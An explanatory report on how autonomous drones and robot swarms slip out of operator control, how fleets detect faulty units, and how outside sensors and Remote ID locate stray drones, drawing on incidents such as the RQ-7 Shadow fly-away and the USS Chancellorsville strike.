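# Detecting and shutting down autonomous machines that escape control, and why swarms of small ones are harder to stop

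## What losing control of a machine means, and what changes with large numbers

An autonomous machine carries out a task without a person steering each movement. Survey drones, warehouse robots and military reconnaissance aircraft all do this to some degree. In normal use, a person still sets the task and can call it off. An operator loses control when the machine does something the operator does not want and cannot stop in time. Drone pilots use the term "fly-away" for a drone that leaves its planned area and stops responding.

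A fleet is any set of machines under one operator or maker. A swarm is a fleet whose members coordinate with one another, with or without a central controller. A thousand delivery drones that never exchange messages are a fleet but not a swarm.

### Four ways to lose control

The simplest way to lose control of a machine is to lose the link to it, and the machine can then travel well beyond that link's reach. In January 2017 US soldiers in southern Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound reconnaissance drone, and lost contact with it almost immediately, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), a notice from a US defence information centre. The drone's software should have responded to the lost link, for instance by flying it home, but did not. A hiker later found the aircraft in a tree in Colorado, some 600 miles away. Fortune (2017) put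 the Shadow's normal range at 77 miles, and CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* put it at about 134. Both figures presumably describe how far the ground station can reach, since CBS News also gives a flying time of eight or nine hours, which is enough for the whole trip at 70 to 80 miles an hour.

When a fault occurs on board, the link still works but a part such as the compass, a motor or the flight computer has failed, so the machine receives commands but cannot carry them out. Operators may struggle to tell this from a broken link, because in both cases the machine doesn't respond to commands.

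A hijacked machine still works, but someone else supplies its signals. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists hijacking among the security concerns in *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023). A hijacker need not take over the command channel. Many drones navigate by satellite, and a transmitter that imitates the satellites can feed a drone false positions until it flies off course, which engineers call spoofing. Jamming is a cruder method in which a strong signal on the satellites' own frequencies leaves the drone lost, as the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media explains. This is closer to a broken link than to a hijacking. Spoofing and jamming are hard to tell apart afterwards. Ukrainian drones crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within three days in March 2026, and Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, in *The Baltic states respond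 to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, think Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause. That does not settle whether Russia steered the drones there or only jammed their navigation.

Operators can also lose control of a machine that is neither broken nor hacked, when its program leads to behaviour nobody wanted. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, describes how this could happen to Russia's V2U attack drone. Each drone's wing colour sets its place in an order. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next, and if the second drone's cameras show that the first has missed, the second takes over the first's target. A drone that loses sight of the one before it may act ahead of its turn, and the drones behind it then follow. The article presents this as a risk and reports no actual accident.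 A health check would not detect the problem, because each drone would be working as programmed.

### The shutdown chain

Stopping a stray machine takes six steps. Somebody must notice that something is wrong, identify and locate the machine, decide to act, reach the machine, make it stop, and confirm that it has stopped. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If every step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain succeeds 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74 per cent. (The 95 is an illustration, not a measurement.)

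On 16 November 2013, a control team on shore lost control of a single target drone, which hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu, California. The team was flying the 13-foot BQM-74 straight at the ship to exercise its defences and planned to turn it away before it got there. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the team sent the order to turn, but the drone stayed on course. It made a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million.

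The attempt to reach the drone failed, at least partly because of problems on shore. The Navy's investigators found that the control system was wrongly configured, that a surge of network messages made it unstable, and that the radio band was crowded, according to passages quoted in *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on the naval commentator's blog Navy Matters. The controllers knew that the system had malfunctioned several times that day but did not tell the ship's crew.

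The ship had guns and its radar was tracking the drone, so it could have shot the drone down itself, but the crew could not tell whether the drone was really inbound. In earlier exercises, the display had kept showing drones as inbound after they had turned away, so a drone that really was inbound looked the same as the others. The ship's weapons system recommended firing, but the crew did not fire. The drone struck at 13:14:00. The test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later, at 13:14:17. A BQM-74 covers about four and a half kilometres in that time at its top speed of 515 knots. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed false confidence, because nearly everyone involved had thought a hit extremely unlikely and so was slower to notice the danger and decide what to do.

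The four ways of losing control interfere with different steps. A broken link prevents the operator from reaching the machine. A fault on board can keep the machine from stopping even when it receives the stop command. A hijacker can make the machine's location unreliable, because a spoofed drone reports a false position. A machine following a bad program may be easy to reach, but the problem is hard to notice because nothing on board registers an error.

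Operators can easily neglect to confirm what happened to a machine after they lose contact with it. The Shadow's crew knew at once that they had lost contact. The Army searched the area, found nothing, and concluded without proof that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby. The error came to light only when a hiker found the drone nine days after the launch.

People who meet somebody else's stray drone have to go through the same chain of steps with less information. On 14 August 2026, a drone flew too low for Romanian military radar and crashed in a forest (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *Drone crashes, sparks forest fire near Romania's border with Ukraine*). A local mayor said it had passed so low that one could practically read the writing on it, but search teams could not find the wreck at first because the location from an emergency call was wrong. Six days later, radar picked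 up a group of targets near the border almost an hour before one of them crossed, and two fighter jets took off. The drone still came down by itself three minutes after entering Romania (Güldoğan, 2026, *Drone crashes in Romania after entering airspace near Ukrainian border*).

Drones entered Romanian airspace 47 times between the start of the war and 24 September 2026, and defenders shot down four, according to Dumitrescu's *Drone crashes in Romania's northeast Suceava County, no damage or casualties reported*. That ratio probably overstates the failure, because some of these flights lasted only three or four minutes and ended harmlessly, and holding fire may have been the better decision in those cases.

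### Off is not the same as safe

A successful shutdown can still endanger people. In May 2026 a Romanian pilot shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia with a single missile. The remains landed several hundred metres from a residential building, and it was unclear whether the drone carried a warhead, according to the partisan US outlet The Blaze (*Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies*, 2026).

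The effect of cutting a machine's power depends largely on what the machine uses it for. A wheeled robot on level ground stops, though it may block a doorway or a railway crossing. A quadcopter falls, because all its lift comes from its rotors. If someone cuts its motors at 50 metres, it hits the ground a little over three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A winged drone can glide for a while but may not reach a safe place to land.

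This is why it matters whether a stop is hard or soft. A hard stop cuts the power immediately. A soft stop ends the task in a controlled way, for example by landing, and some machines start one automatically when they lose their signal. A soft stop is usually safer for people below, but it needs working motors and sensors and some remaining battery, which a faulty machine may not have.

Fear that stopping a machine will cause harm can also delay the decision to stop it. A reader comment beneath the Navy Matters article quotes a passage from the Chancellorsville investigation describing a widespread belief in the fleet that firing on a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would cause significant shrapnel damage to the ship. This belief may have influenced the crew, though Harris blamed overconfidence.

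### Central control, decentralised control and full autonomy

Swarms also differ in where decisions are made. *Drone Swarms*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes three levels of control based on the GAO's work. Under central control, human operators direct the vehicles individually, though in the GAO's own wording the centre can also be a ground station or a single control drone. Under decentralised control, an operator still sends commands, but the vehicles also signal to one another. In a fully autonomous swarm, people set an objective and the vehicles coordinate without further human intervention.

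Under central control, an operator can stop every machine from one place, but an attacker can also target that place. In a decentralised swarm, a stop command may have to pass from unit to unit. A fully autonomous swarm can work without a command channel, so an operator can stop it by command only if its designers included one anyway.

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, distinguishes swarms from what he calls drones en masse, meaning many drones that follow human orders or a preset program and do not communicate with one another. Disrupting the messages between drones can break up a swarm but has no effect on drones en masse, though these need much more human attention.

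A swarm can also switch between central and local control. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) proposes robots that follow a central planner in good conditions and coordinate locally under stress, such as when a connection breaks, an operator is unavailable or commands look corrupt. The switch can be partial, so a cluster in a radio dead zone can coordinate locally while the rest stay under the planner. This is a reasonable way to keep robots useful when things go wrong, but it complicates shutdown. A lost connection or a suspicious command is also a good reason to want to shut the group down, and these robots would leave central control at those moments.

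Most swarms in combat are more modest than this. The Straits Times article describes a Ukrainian system, Pasika, whose drones fly to an area and circle there until an operator tells them to strike. It also describes a mini-swarm from the company Swarmer, in which one person controls a scout and two bombers. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in one test had full authority to choose and strike targets, but Kyiv has not confirmed it.

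### The Perdix test

The standard example of a swarm without a leader is the Perdix test of October 2016, in which three F/A-18 fighters released 103 drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and had a wingspan of just under 12 inches, according to the *Perdix Fact Sheet* from the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon office behind the project. The Department of Defense announced the test the following January and said the swarm had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing".

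Self-healing here means that the remaining drones rearrange themselves, not that destroyed drones are repaired. William Roper, who directed the office, told CBS that the drones sent one another their position and current activity many times a second, Stars and Stripes reported. If one of the 103 drops out, its messages stop, and the other 102 adjust their formation and continue. Shooting down a lead aircraft could leave its followers without directions, but no single Perdix drone is essential to the rest. Stopping the task by removing drones therefore requires removing so many that the rest can no longer perform it.

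That number is unknown. The claim that the swarm adapts to losses comes from its developer, and neither the announcement nor the fact sheet gives figures for how the swarm performed as drones dropped out.

A swarm with no leader can still have a person in charge. Perdix operators chose from a set of "plays", such as surveying a field, and the software worked out how to carry out the chosen play but could not change it. In principle, operators could use one more play to land every drone, provided that the order reached them all. Even without an order, the drones could not fly for long. The fact sheet gives an endurance of just over 20 minutes, and Inverse noted that the drones then lost power and drifted to the ground.

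### What numbers change

Five things change when one machine becomes hundreds:

- Operator attention runs short. Even a small military drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, by the Straits Times article's count, and the Perdix fact sheet calls individual control of 100 drones "overwhelming".
- Radio capacity becomes a limit. If every unit exchanges messages with every other, 103 units make 5,253 pairs and 1,000 units make 499,500.
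- Some units are left over: a stop that works on 99 machines in 100 leaves about ten survivors in a fleet of 1,000.
- Failures can be shared, as they probably were when Russian interference sent drones into three Baltic countries in March 2026.
- The cost per stop starts to matter. Estonia's one drone took a fighter jet and a missile, and Roper told reporters, as Warrior Maven recorded, that defending against many cheap drones takes more time and money than launching them.

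## How a fleet detects its own faulty units

Nobody can watch a thousand machines individually, so in a large fleet software must detect the faulty units. It can run on the operator's computer, which collects reports from every unit, or on the units themselves, which monitor their neighbours.

### What the operator's computer can check

A drone or robot typically sends its operator a short status message at fixed intervals, say once a second, with its position, speed, battery charge and any error codes. The simplest check is whether the message arrives at all. Each message acts as a heartbeat and resets a watchdog timer for that unit. If the timer reaches five seconds, for example, the computer raises an alarm. It waits that long because radio links lose messages all the time. If one message in 100 goes missing, a fleet of 1,000 loses about ten every second, but any one unit would lose five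 in a row by chance only once in ten billion tries. (Real losses come in bursts, as when a drone passes behind a building, so the true odds are much worse.)

A heartbeat, the signal a robot broadcasts at regular intervals to show it is working, proves only that the radio and the electronics feeding it still work. *Bugs with Features* (2025), a paper on robots that follow one another by sight, points out that a robot that has stopped moving but keeps broadcasting may go unnoticed.

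Error codes come from tests that the unit runs on itself. Its software might compare a motor's intended speed with its actual speed. Anders Christensen's dissertation, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, shows that a single trained detector can recognise several faults in a robot's sensors and motors. But self-testing usually can't catch a failed power supply or onboard computer, because the failure also disables the part that would report it (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017, *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*).

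The operator's computer can also compare each unit's reported position with its planned position at that moment. This can reveal a machine that is in the wrong place even though all its parts work. The check fails for a spoofed drone because the position it reports is false.

Wind and satellite error push every healthy drone slightly off its path, so the computer needs a threshold for deciding when a drone is faulty. Factories set such thresholds with control charts. Engineers record how much a measurement varies when everything works, draw limits around that range, and investigate anything outside it. The researchers Harrou and Sun applied this method to swarms, using the robots' positions relative to one another, according to the trade news site I-Connect007. They tested it on sudden faults, slow drifts, random wandering and complete stops, and reported significantly better detection than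 existing methods. All the tests used simulated robots, according to Asia Research News.

### False alarms in a fleet of 1,000

If each healthy unit has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm during an outing, a fleet of 1,000 healthy units produces an average of one false alarm per outing. The chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

Whether that rate of false alarms is tolerable depends on how often units fail. If each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a fault on an outing, the fleet will average one real fault and ten false alarms every ten outings. An operator who investigates every alarm will find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven, and may well start to ignore them. The misleading display on the Chancellorsville posed a similar problem.

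Even 0.1 per cent is a demanding target, because it covers the whole outing and the computer checks each unit many times. At one check a second, a 20-minute flight has 1,200 checks. Say a healthy drone's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Control charts often set the limit at three standard deviations, here 6 metres. A healthy drone would cross that line on 0.27 per cent of checks, or about three times per flight, and the fleet would produce more than 3,000 false alarms. A limit of five standard deviations, or 10 metres, cuts the risk to about 0.07 per cent per drone per flight, which is less than one false alarm for the whole fleet. (This treats each check as independent. Real position errors change slowly, so they would cause fewer separate alarms.)

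Raising the limit from 6 metres to 10 delays true alarms. Ignoring random error, a faulty drone that drifts sideways at half a metre a second reaches 6 metres after 12 seconds and 10 metres after 20. The extra eight seconds are worth accepting to remove thousands of false alarms, unless the drone is flying next to a crowd.

### Robots that watch for a missing flash

More robots mean more data to process and more places to look for a fault. But a larger group also lets robots diagnose one another and share the work, as the survey *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* notes. If a robot's computer dies and it can't report anything, a neighbour may notice.

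*From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) presents a method, modelled on fireflies that flash in unison, for robots to detect failed neighbours using only the lights they see. Each robot flashes its LEDs at regular intervals and adjusts its timing when it sees others flash, until nearby robots flash together. The robots then treat any neighbour that stays dark when a flash is due as failed. Because the flashes are synchronised, a robot can check all its neighbours at once and does not need a separate timer for each.

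Millard's thesis on fault detection includes a picture of ten real s-bot robots flashing together under this algorithm. According to the project page of IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory that developed it, robots detected failed neighbours correctly and promptly, and a simulated group that could repair its members survived fairly high failure rates. But Tarapore and colleagues point out that the tests covered only robots that had failed completely. A robot with dead motors and working lights would keep flashing, so its neighbours could miss the fault.

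### Why a half-broken robot does more harm than a dead one

That gap matters because the robots that keep signalling can do the most damage. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined six ways a robot could fail in a swarm that stays together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If there are too few, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns around.

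A robot whose motors fail while its radio works stays in this network. When the others try to move on, they begin to lose contact with it and turn back, so it acts as an anchor. A robot that loses all power drops out of the network, and the others steer around it like any other obstacle.

Winfield and Nembrini combined the six faults with five swarm behaviours, such as staying together or moving towards a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious ones. In all six serious cases, a fault in the motors or control software left a robot stuck in place but still in contact. Winfield and Nembrini reached these results by reasoning and did not measure how often such faults happen. They also ranked the effects by how much they harm the swarm's task. They count a robot that wanders off with a dead radio as a minor problem because the swarm carries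 on without it, although this is one of the worst outcomes for anyone worried about escaped machines.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the anchor effect on ten real e-pucks, wheeled robots 7.5 centimetres across. The robots moved together towards a beacon, using infrared signals to stay close. The experimenters made one or two robots fail and timed how long the rest took to get away, repeating each case ten times.

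| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance clear) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one robot with dead motors delayed it by about nine. When two robots had dead motors, the swarm broke down completely in four runs and left up to three healthy robots behind in the others.

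Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled larger swarms. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so in their model the time it needs to get away grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. A swarm of 40 would need almost an hour. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, between four and five of the 40 would fail during that hour. The model assumes that a swarm can cope with up to 10 per cent of its robots failing, here four, so this swarm has only about an even chance of keeping going. Raising the average to 24 hours increases the size at which a swarm is still 90 per cent reliable from 20 robots to 70. These figures are extrapolated from experiments with ten robots and one way of moving, so the trend is more believable than the exact sizes.

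### Voting on a neighbour's behaviour

To catch a half-broken robot, the others have to look at what it does. Tarapore and colleagues designed a method for this that needs no description of correct behaviour in advance. Each robot uses a short-range sensor to measure the distance and direction of neighbours up to a metre away. Neighbours also broadcast how sharply they are turning. From this, the robot answers six yes-or-no questions about each neighbour:

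- Has it had another robot within 15 centimetres for most of the last ten seconds?
- Has it had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away for most of that time?
- Has it covered more than 15 per cent of the distance it could have covered at full speed?
- Does it change direction while moving more than 5 per cent of the time?
- Does it do so when other robots are near?
- Does it do so when none are near?

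Robots exchange their answers and adopt the majority answer to each question, which reduces the effect of noisy sensors. The six answers form one of 64 possible patterns. Each robot then runs a small model of the immune system, in which one kind of cell launches attacks and another restrains them. If many neighbours show a pattern, the restraining cells dominate and the robot classes the pattern as normal; if few do, the attacking cells dominate and the robot classes it as abnormal.

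Each robot collects results for nine seconds and takes the majority, so a single abnormal reading does not trigger an alarm. Neighbours then exchange votes for one second. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the result and passes it on through the swarm.

The researchers tested this on 20 simulated e-pucks in an arena three metres square, with one faulty robot in each run. They combined seven faults with five tasks and ran each combination 20 times, for ten minutes each time. The table gives the average share of the time that the swarm identified the faulty robot.

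| Fault | Four simple tasks | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| One or both motors stopped, or obstacle sensors stuck at maximum or giving random readings | 89% | 84%, averaged with the row below |
| Obstacle sensors stuck at zero | 55% | included above |
| Distance-and-direction sensor giving wrong readings | 32% | 1% |

The method is good at finding stopped motors, the fault that anchored the swarm in the earlier experiments. The 1 per cent figure is so low because foraging robots do not use the distance-and-direction sensor while they search for material or carry it home, so a robot with a broken one behaves like the rest. In other runs, healthy robots moved out of the faulty robot's way, which hid the problem. A robot can therefore have a serious fault that goes undetected until it needs the broken part.

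In runs without any faults, the swarm correctly treated robots as normal 97 to 99 per cent of the time. If the same rate held in a fleet of 1,000, between 10 and 30 healthy robots would be under suspicion at any moment. Some of the false alarms in these runs were reasonable, because the robots really were behaving unusually. In two runs, robots that started far from the group wandered alone for up to two minutes before joining it.

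Lengthening the nine-second period always reduced false alarms but delayed detection. Poorly synchronised clocks also delayed detection. In a preliminary test, when the robots' clocks were several seconds apart, the average time to detect a fault rose from 51 seconds to 127, and the share of runs in which the swarm found the fault fell from 90 per cent to 80.

The method has also worked outside simulation. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection*, tested it on seven robots, using three tasks and several kinds of sensor and motor fault. They report that it detected faults reliably even when the swarm changed its behaviour partway through, though seven robots is far fewer than a fleet of hundreds.

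### When most of the swarm has the same fault

Any method that flags units that behave differently from the rest assumes that most units are healthy. If most of them share a fault, the software accepts the faulty behaviour as normal and may even flag the healthy minority. A bad update, widespread jamming or bad weather can affect most of a fleet at once. In 2023, strong wind brought down most of the drones in a light show over Melbourne.

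When the Tarapore team made all 20 simulated robots switch from one behaviour to another at the same instant, false alarms stayed at or below 1 per cent. That is useful when the switch is intentional, but the method would presumably have missed a faulty update that made all 20 robots start flocking when they should have been spreading out. Harrou and Sun's control charts have a related weakness because they use relative positions. If false satellite signals shift every drone 200 metres east, the distances between the drones stay the same.

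Researchers have mostly studied the easier problem of spontaneous faults in individual robots. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists five approaches, including the firefly and immune-system methods, and notes that all of them deal with this kind of fault.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* that an outlier filter can reject correct estimates from healthy robots. Their simulated robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white, and the right answer was 25 per cent. An older filter accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average. When a bad robot that reported zero joined a healthy swarm of eight every two minutes, the swarm still reached the right answer with this filter. When half of the original eight reported zero, the average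 fell towards zero and the filter rejected the correct estimates of healthy newcomers, so adding more good robots no longer helped.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the filter with a vote. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. A newcomer cannot vote until it has supplied enough valid estimates. The swarm removed fewer healthy robots when it required ten estimates instead of one. The team also demonstrated the system on real robots in a one-square-metre arena. However, the swarm still relies on its own members to identify faulty units, and units that lie on purpose can vote too.

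A more direct remedy is to compare each robot with something other than its neighbours. In Millard's method, a robot simulates what a neighbour should be doing and compares that with what the neighbour actually does. In principle this can detect a motor fault even if every robot has it. Tarapore and colleagues object that the method requires detailed knowledge of correct behaviour before deployment, and so does not suit robots whose behaviour changes as they adapt. The method also cannot reveal a bad program if the simulation runs a copy of that program, because the simulated robot will make the same mistake. Comparing the drones with the operator's planned path avoids this problem, if somebody can check their real positions without relying on their own reports.

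## Finding and tracing stray devices from outside

A runaway drone may report a false position or nothing at all, so finding it requires equipment that does not depend on the drone's own software. The usual choices are radar, radio receivers, microphones and cameras. These detect either the drone's physical presence or the signals sent to and from it, as the US Department of Justice and other agencies explain in an advisory on drone detection.

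### Why small drones are hard to detect by radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The delay gives the target's distance, and the antenna's direction gives the target's bearing. The echo's strength depends on the target's radar cross-section, an area in square metres that varies with its shape and material as well as its size.

On the way out, the pulse spreads over an ever larger sphere, so its power per square metre falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads in the same way on its way back. The received power therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance:

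P_r = P_t G_t G_r λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, G_t and G_r are the gains of the two antennas (how tightly they focus), λ is the wavelength, σ is the radar cross-section and R is the distance. The radar loses the target when P_r drops below the weakest echo it can detect. With everything else fixed, the maximum range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ. If the cross-section is 1/100 as large, the maximum range falls to (1/100)^¼ ≈ 0.32 times the original. Restoring the original range with a stronger transmitter would take 100 times the power.

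A DJI Phantom, a common small quadcopter, can have a radar cross-section as low as 0.005 square metres. That is a twentieth of the 0.1 square metres that *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) gives as the usual threshold for calling an aircraft stealthy. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so a radar that can just detect a one-square-metre target at 50 kilometres would detect the Phantom at about 13 kilometres.

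Real radars can do far worse. In tests by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, standard airport radar could not reliably track such quadcopters beyond 500 metres, according to the survey *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026). Most of the shortfall must come from the difficulty of separating the drone's echo from everything around it. If weak echoes were the only problem, the same radar would lose a one-square-metre target at about 1.9 kilometres, but airport radars track light aircraft for tens of kilometres.

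### Clutter, birds and low flight

Trees, buildings and the ground return much stronger echoes than a small drone. Radars remove most of these unwanted echoes, called clutter, by measuring how fast each target moves towards or away from the antenna and discarding the slow ones. This works for airliners, which are fast, but small, low targets typically move at only 5 to 20 metres a second, according to the survey. A filter strict enough to remove cars and swaying branches can remove the drone too. A looser filter lets in birds, which have speeds and echoes similar to a drone's.

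Radar can use propellers to tell a drone from a bird. The spinning blades add tiny, rapid shifts, known as micro-Doppler, to the frequency of the echo. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) tested this on five drones in a city. With a clear line of sight, the detection rate was 97 per cent in the best case and 60 per cent for the smallest drone. Buildings in the way lowered the rate by only two to four percentage points for the three drones with results for both conditions. The three drones with plastic propellers had the lowest detection rates.

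The whole system recognised 87 per cent of drones, and 81 per cent of its drone alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how many drones the test data contained. Near a lake with hundreds of gulls and one drone, most alarms would probably be false. The recognition rate matters more for a swarm. If the radar scanned each drone only once, it would miss about 130 in 1,000. Repeated scans would find some of those, but not the ones whose propellers barely show up on radar.

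Low-flying drones are also hard to detect because radar cannot reach far beyond the horizon. Over flat, open ground, a radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 2,000 metres from up to about 200 kilometres away. The limit falls to about 60 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres and about 39 kilometres for one at 25 metres. Hills and forests shorten these distances. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, according to the country's defence minister, Martin Herem, in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026).

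Radar can also miscount a group. A one-degree beam is about 175 metres wide at a distance of ten kilometres. Drones at the same distance from the antenna can appear as a single target if they fly closer together than that. An operator might then stop one drone and think none are left.

### Radio receivers, microphones and cameras

A radio receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot. One receiver with a directional antenna gives a bearing on the drone, and two in different places locate it where their bearings cross. The same method can locate the pilot, which radar cannot do. Range depends on the drone's transmitter, the terrain and other radio traffic. DroneLife (2025) reports that in a study led by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, receivers reliably picked up drones' identification broadcasts within one mile but almost never beyond ten.

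Radio receivers also raise legal questions, because some can extract what the drone and its pilot send each other. In November 2026 the Department of Justice concluded that US police can, with a few exceptions, use all four kinds of sensor without breaking federal surveillance laws (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*). Intercepting some drone transmissions still requires a separate legal assessment, according to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026). To protect privacy, radio sensors typically process the raw signal immediately and discard it (Department of Defense, *Guide for the Science of Counter UAS Operations*). This presumably leaves investigators less evidence for tracing the drone later.

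Microphones can detect drones that send no radio signals, but sound fades quickly. In open air it loses about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a small drone that measures 75 decibels at one metre measures only 35 at 100 metres, which wind or traffic can drown out. Sound also takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, and in that time a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 metres. Microphones work much better on the large petrol-engined drones that stray into the Baltic states than on small electric ones. Herem expects acoustic sensors and more radars to improve Estonia's coverage significantly, and thinks such equipment already gives Latvia a slightly better picture of its airspace.

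Cameras can show what a target is and whether it carries anything, but they must first be pointed at it. In an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a 30-centimetre drone one kilometre away is about one pixel wide. A zoom lens that covers only three degrees makes the drone more than 20 pixels wide, but misses 95 per cent of the original view. Operators therefore often use radar to find a target and a camera to identify it. Infrared cameras can pick up warm motors at night, but fog and low cloud hamper both infrared and ordinary cameras.

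### How Remote ID leads to an owner

All of these sensors can find a drone without revealing who owns it. Remote ID fills that gap with a signal in which the drone broadcasts its identity and position, rather like a digital number plate. In the United States it works as follows:

1. The drone broadcasts its serial number, position, altitude, speed and the time over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A drone with built-in Remote ID also sends the position of the pilot's control station and any emergency status, according to Rupprecht Law, an American aviation law firm. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module, which gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's position.
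2. Most phones within range can receive the message. The public sees a serial number but not a name.
3. A police officer submits the serial number to DiSCVR, a search service run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most officers have to go through a Homeland Security partner or an FAA agent, because few agencies have direct access.
4. DiSCVR searches the FAA's registration and flight-authorisation records and returns any match, as the FAA explains. The officer can then contact the registered owner, who may not be the person flying the drone.

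In a fly-away, the pilot's position may be the most useful item in the drone's message, because an officer can go there and ask what happened without searching a database. It also works well for centrally controlled fleets, because one decoded message can lead to the operator of every drone in the fleet.

The Remote ID requirement in Part 89 of the FAA's regulations has covered drones over 249 grams, and lighter ones flown commercially, since 16 March 2024, with some exceptions. Owners can fly without Remote ID at certain FAA-recognised sites, often model-aircraft clubs. The EU has a similar system under Regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947. Since January 2024 it has required Remote ID on most new drones with an EU class label, except the lightest class, and on drones flown under the stricter rules for riskier operations. EU drones broadcast the operator's registration number as well as the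 drone's serial number, so police can identify the responsible person more directly.

### Missing and false Remote ID

Many American drones that should broadcast do not. Wallace's team found that barely half of registered commercial drones, and about a third of recreational ones, were broadcasting during the study. Rupprecht Law checked registered aircraft from four makers and found that 4,612 of them, or 62 per cent, appeared not to comply. This is one lawyer's count and covers only those makers, but it also suggests non-compliance is common.

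A missing Remote ID signal does not prove that anyone broke the law. DroneDJ (2024) reported that software updates that year turned off Remote ID on two light DJI models when they carried their standard battery, which kept them under 250 grams. Flying them without the signal was legal for a hobbyist but not for a commercial pilot. The FAA likewise warns that a flight with no match in DiSCVR is not necessarily illegal.

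Some broadcasts also contain the wrong information. SkySafe, a company that sells drone tracking, found that 43 per cent of the Parrot drones it picked up sent identifiers that did not meet the standard, because the older ones followed a French format. A malicious operator could copy another drone's serial number, since nothing in the required message proves who sent it. Remote ID also normally relies on satellite navigation, so a drone that receives fake navigation signals will broadcast a false position. Receivers that measure the direction of the broadcast can detect this, because the signal will come from somewhere other than the reported position.

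Police have been slow to use Remote ID. Local forces knew little about it when auditors contacted them for GAO's *Drones* (2024), which found that locating the operator was one of their biggest challenges. DroneDJ (2026) notes that before DiSCVR, an officer could see a drone's serial number and flight path but not who was flying it. The FAA showed GAO in January 2026 that it had built DiSCVR and demonstrated it to police at a conference that March. The Justice Department chose not to take part and had no direct access. GAO still listed its recommendation on a related Homeland Security app as open, although the department had expected to finish in August 2025.

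Quick identification matters because there are so many incidents. Federal agencies recorded more than 600 drone incursions around American World Cup venues by 20 June 2026, nine days after the tournament began, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Police can look up the drones that broadcast identification, rule out the harmless ones, and concentrate on the rest.

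### Machines that transmit nothing

Radio receivers and Remote ID both depend on the drone transmitting. A drone flying a preset route needs no commands from a pilot, and it can navigate by satellite signals or a camera without transmitting anything. If it also lacks Remote ID, a radio receiver has nothing to pick up and an officer has no serial number to look up. Only sensors that detect the machine itself, such as radar, microphones and cameras, can still find it.

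A consumer drone that loses contact with its pilot may well keep broadcasting Remote ID until it lands or its battery runs out, which makes it easier to find. Drones in many swarms, such as Perdix, also reveal their presence by exchanging messages. Preprogrammed drones that never exchange messages can stay radio-silent however many there are.

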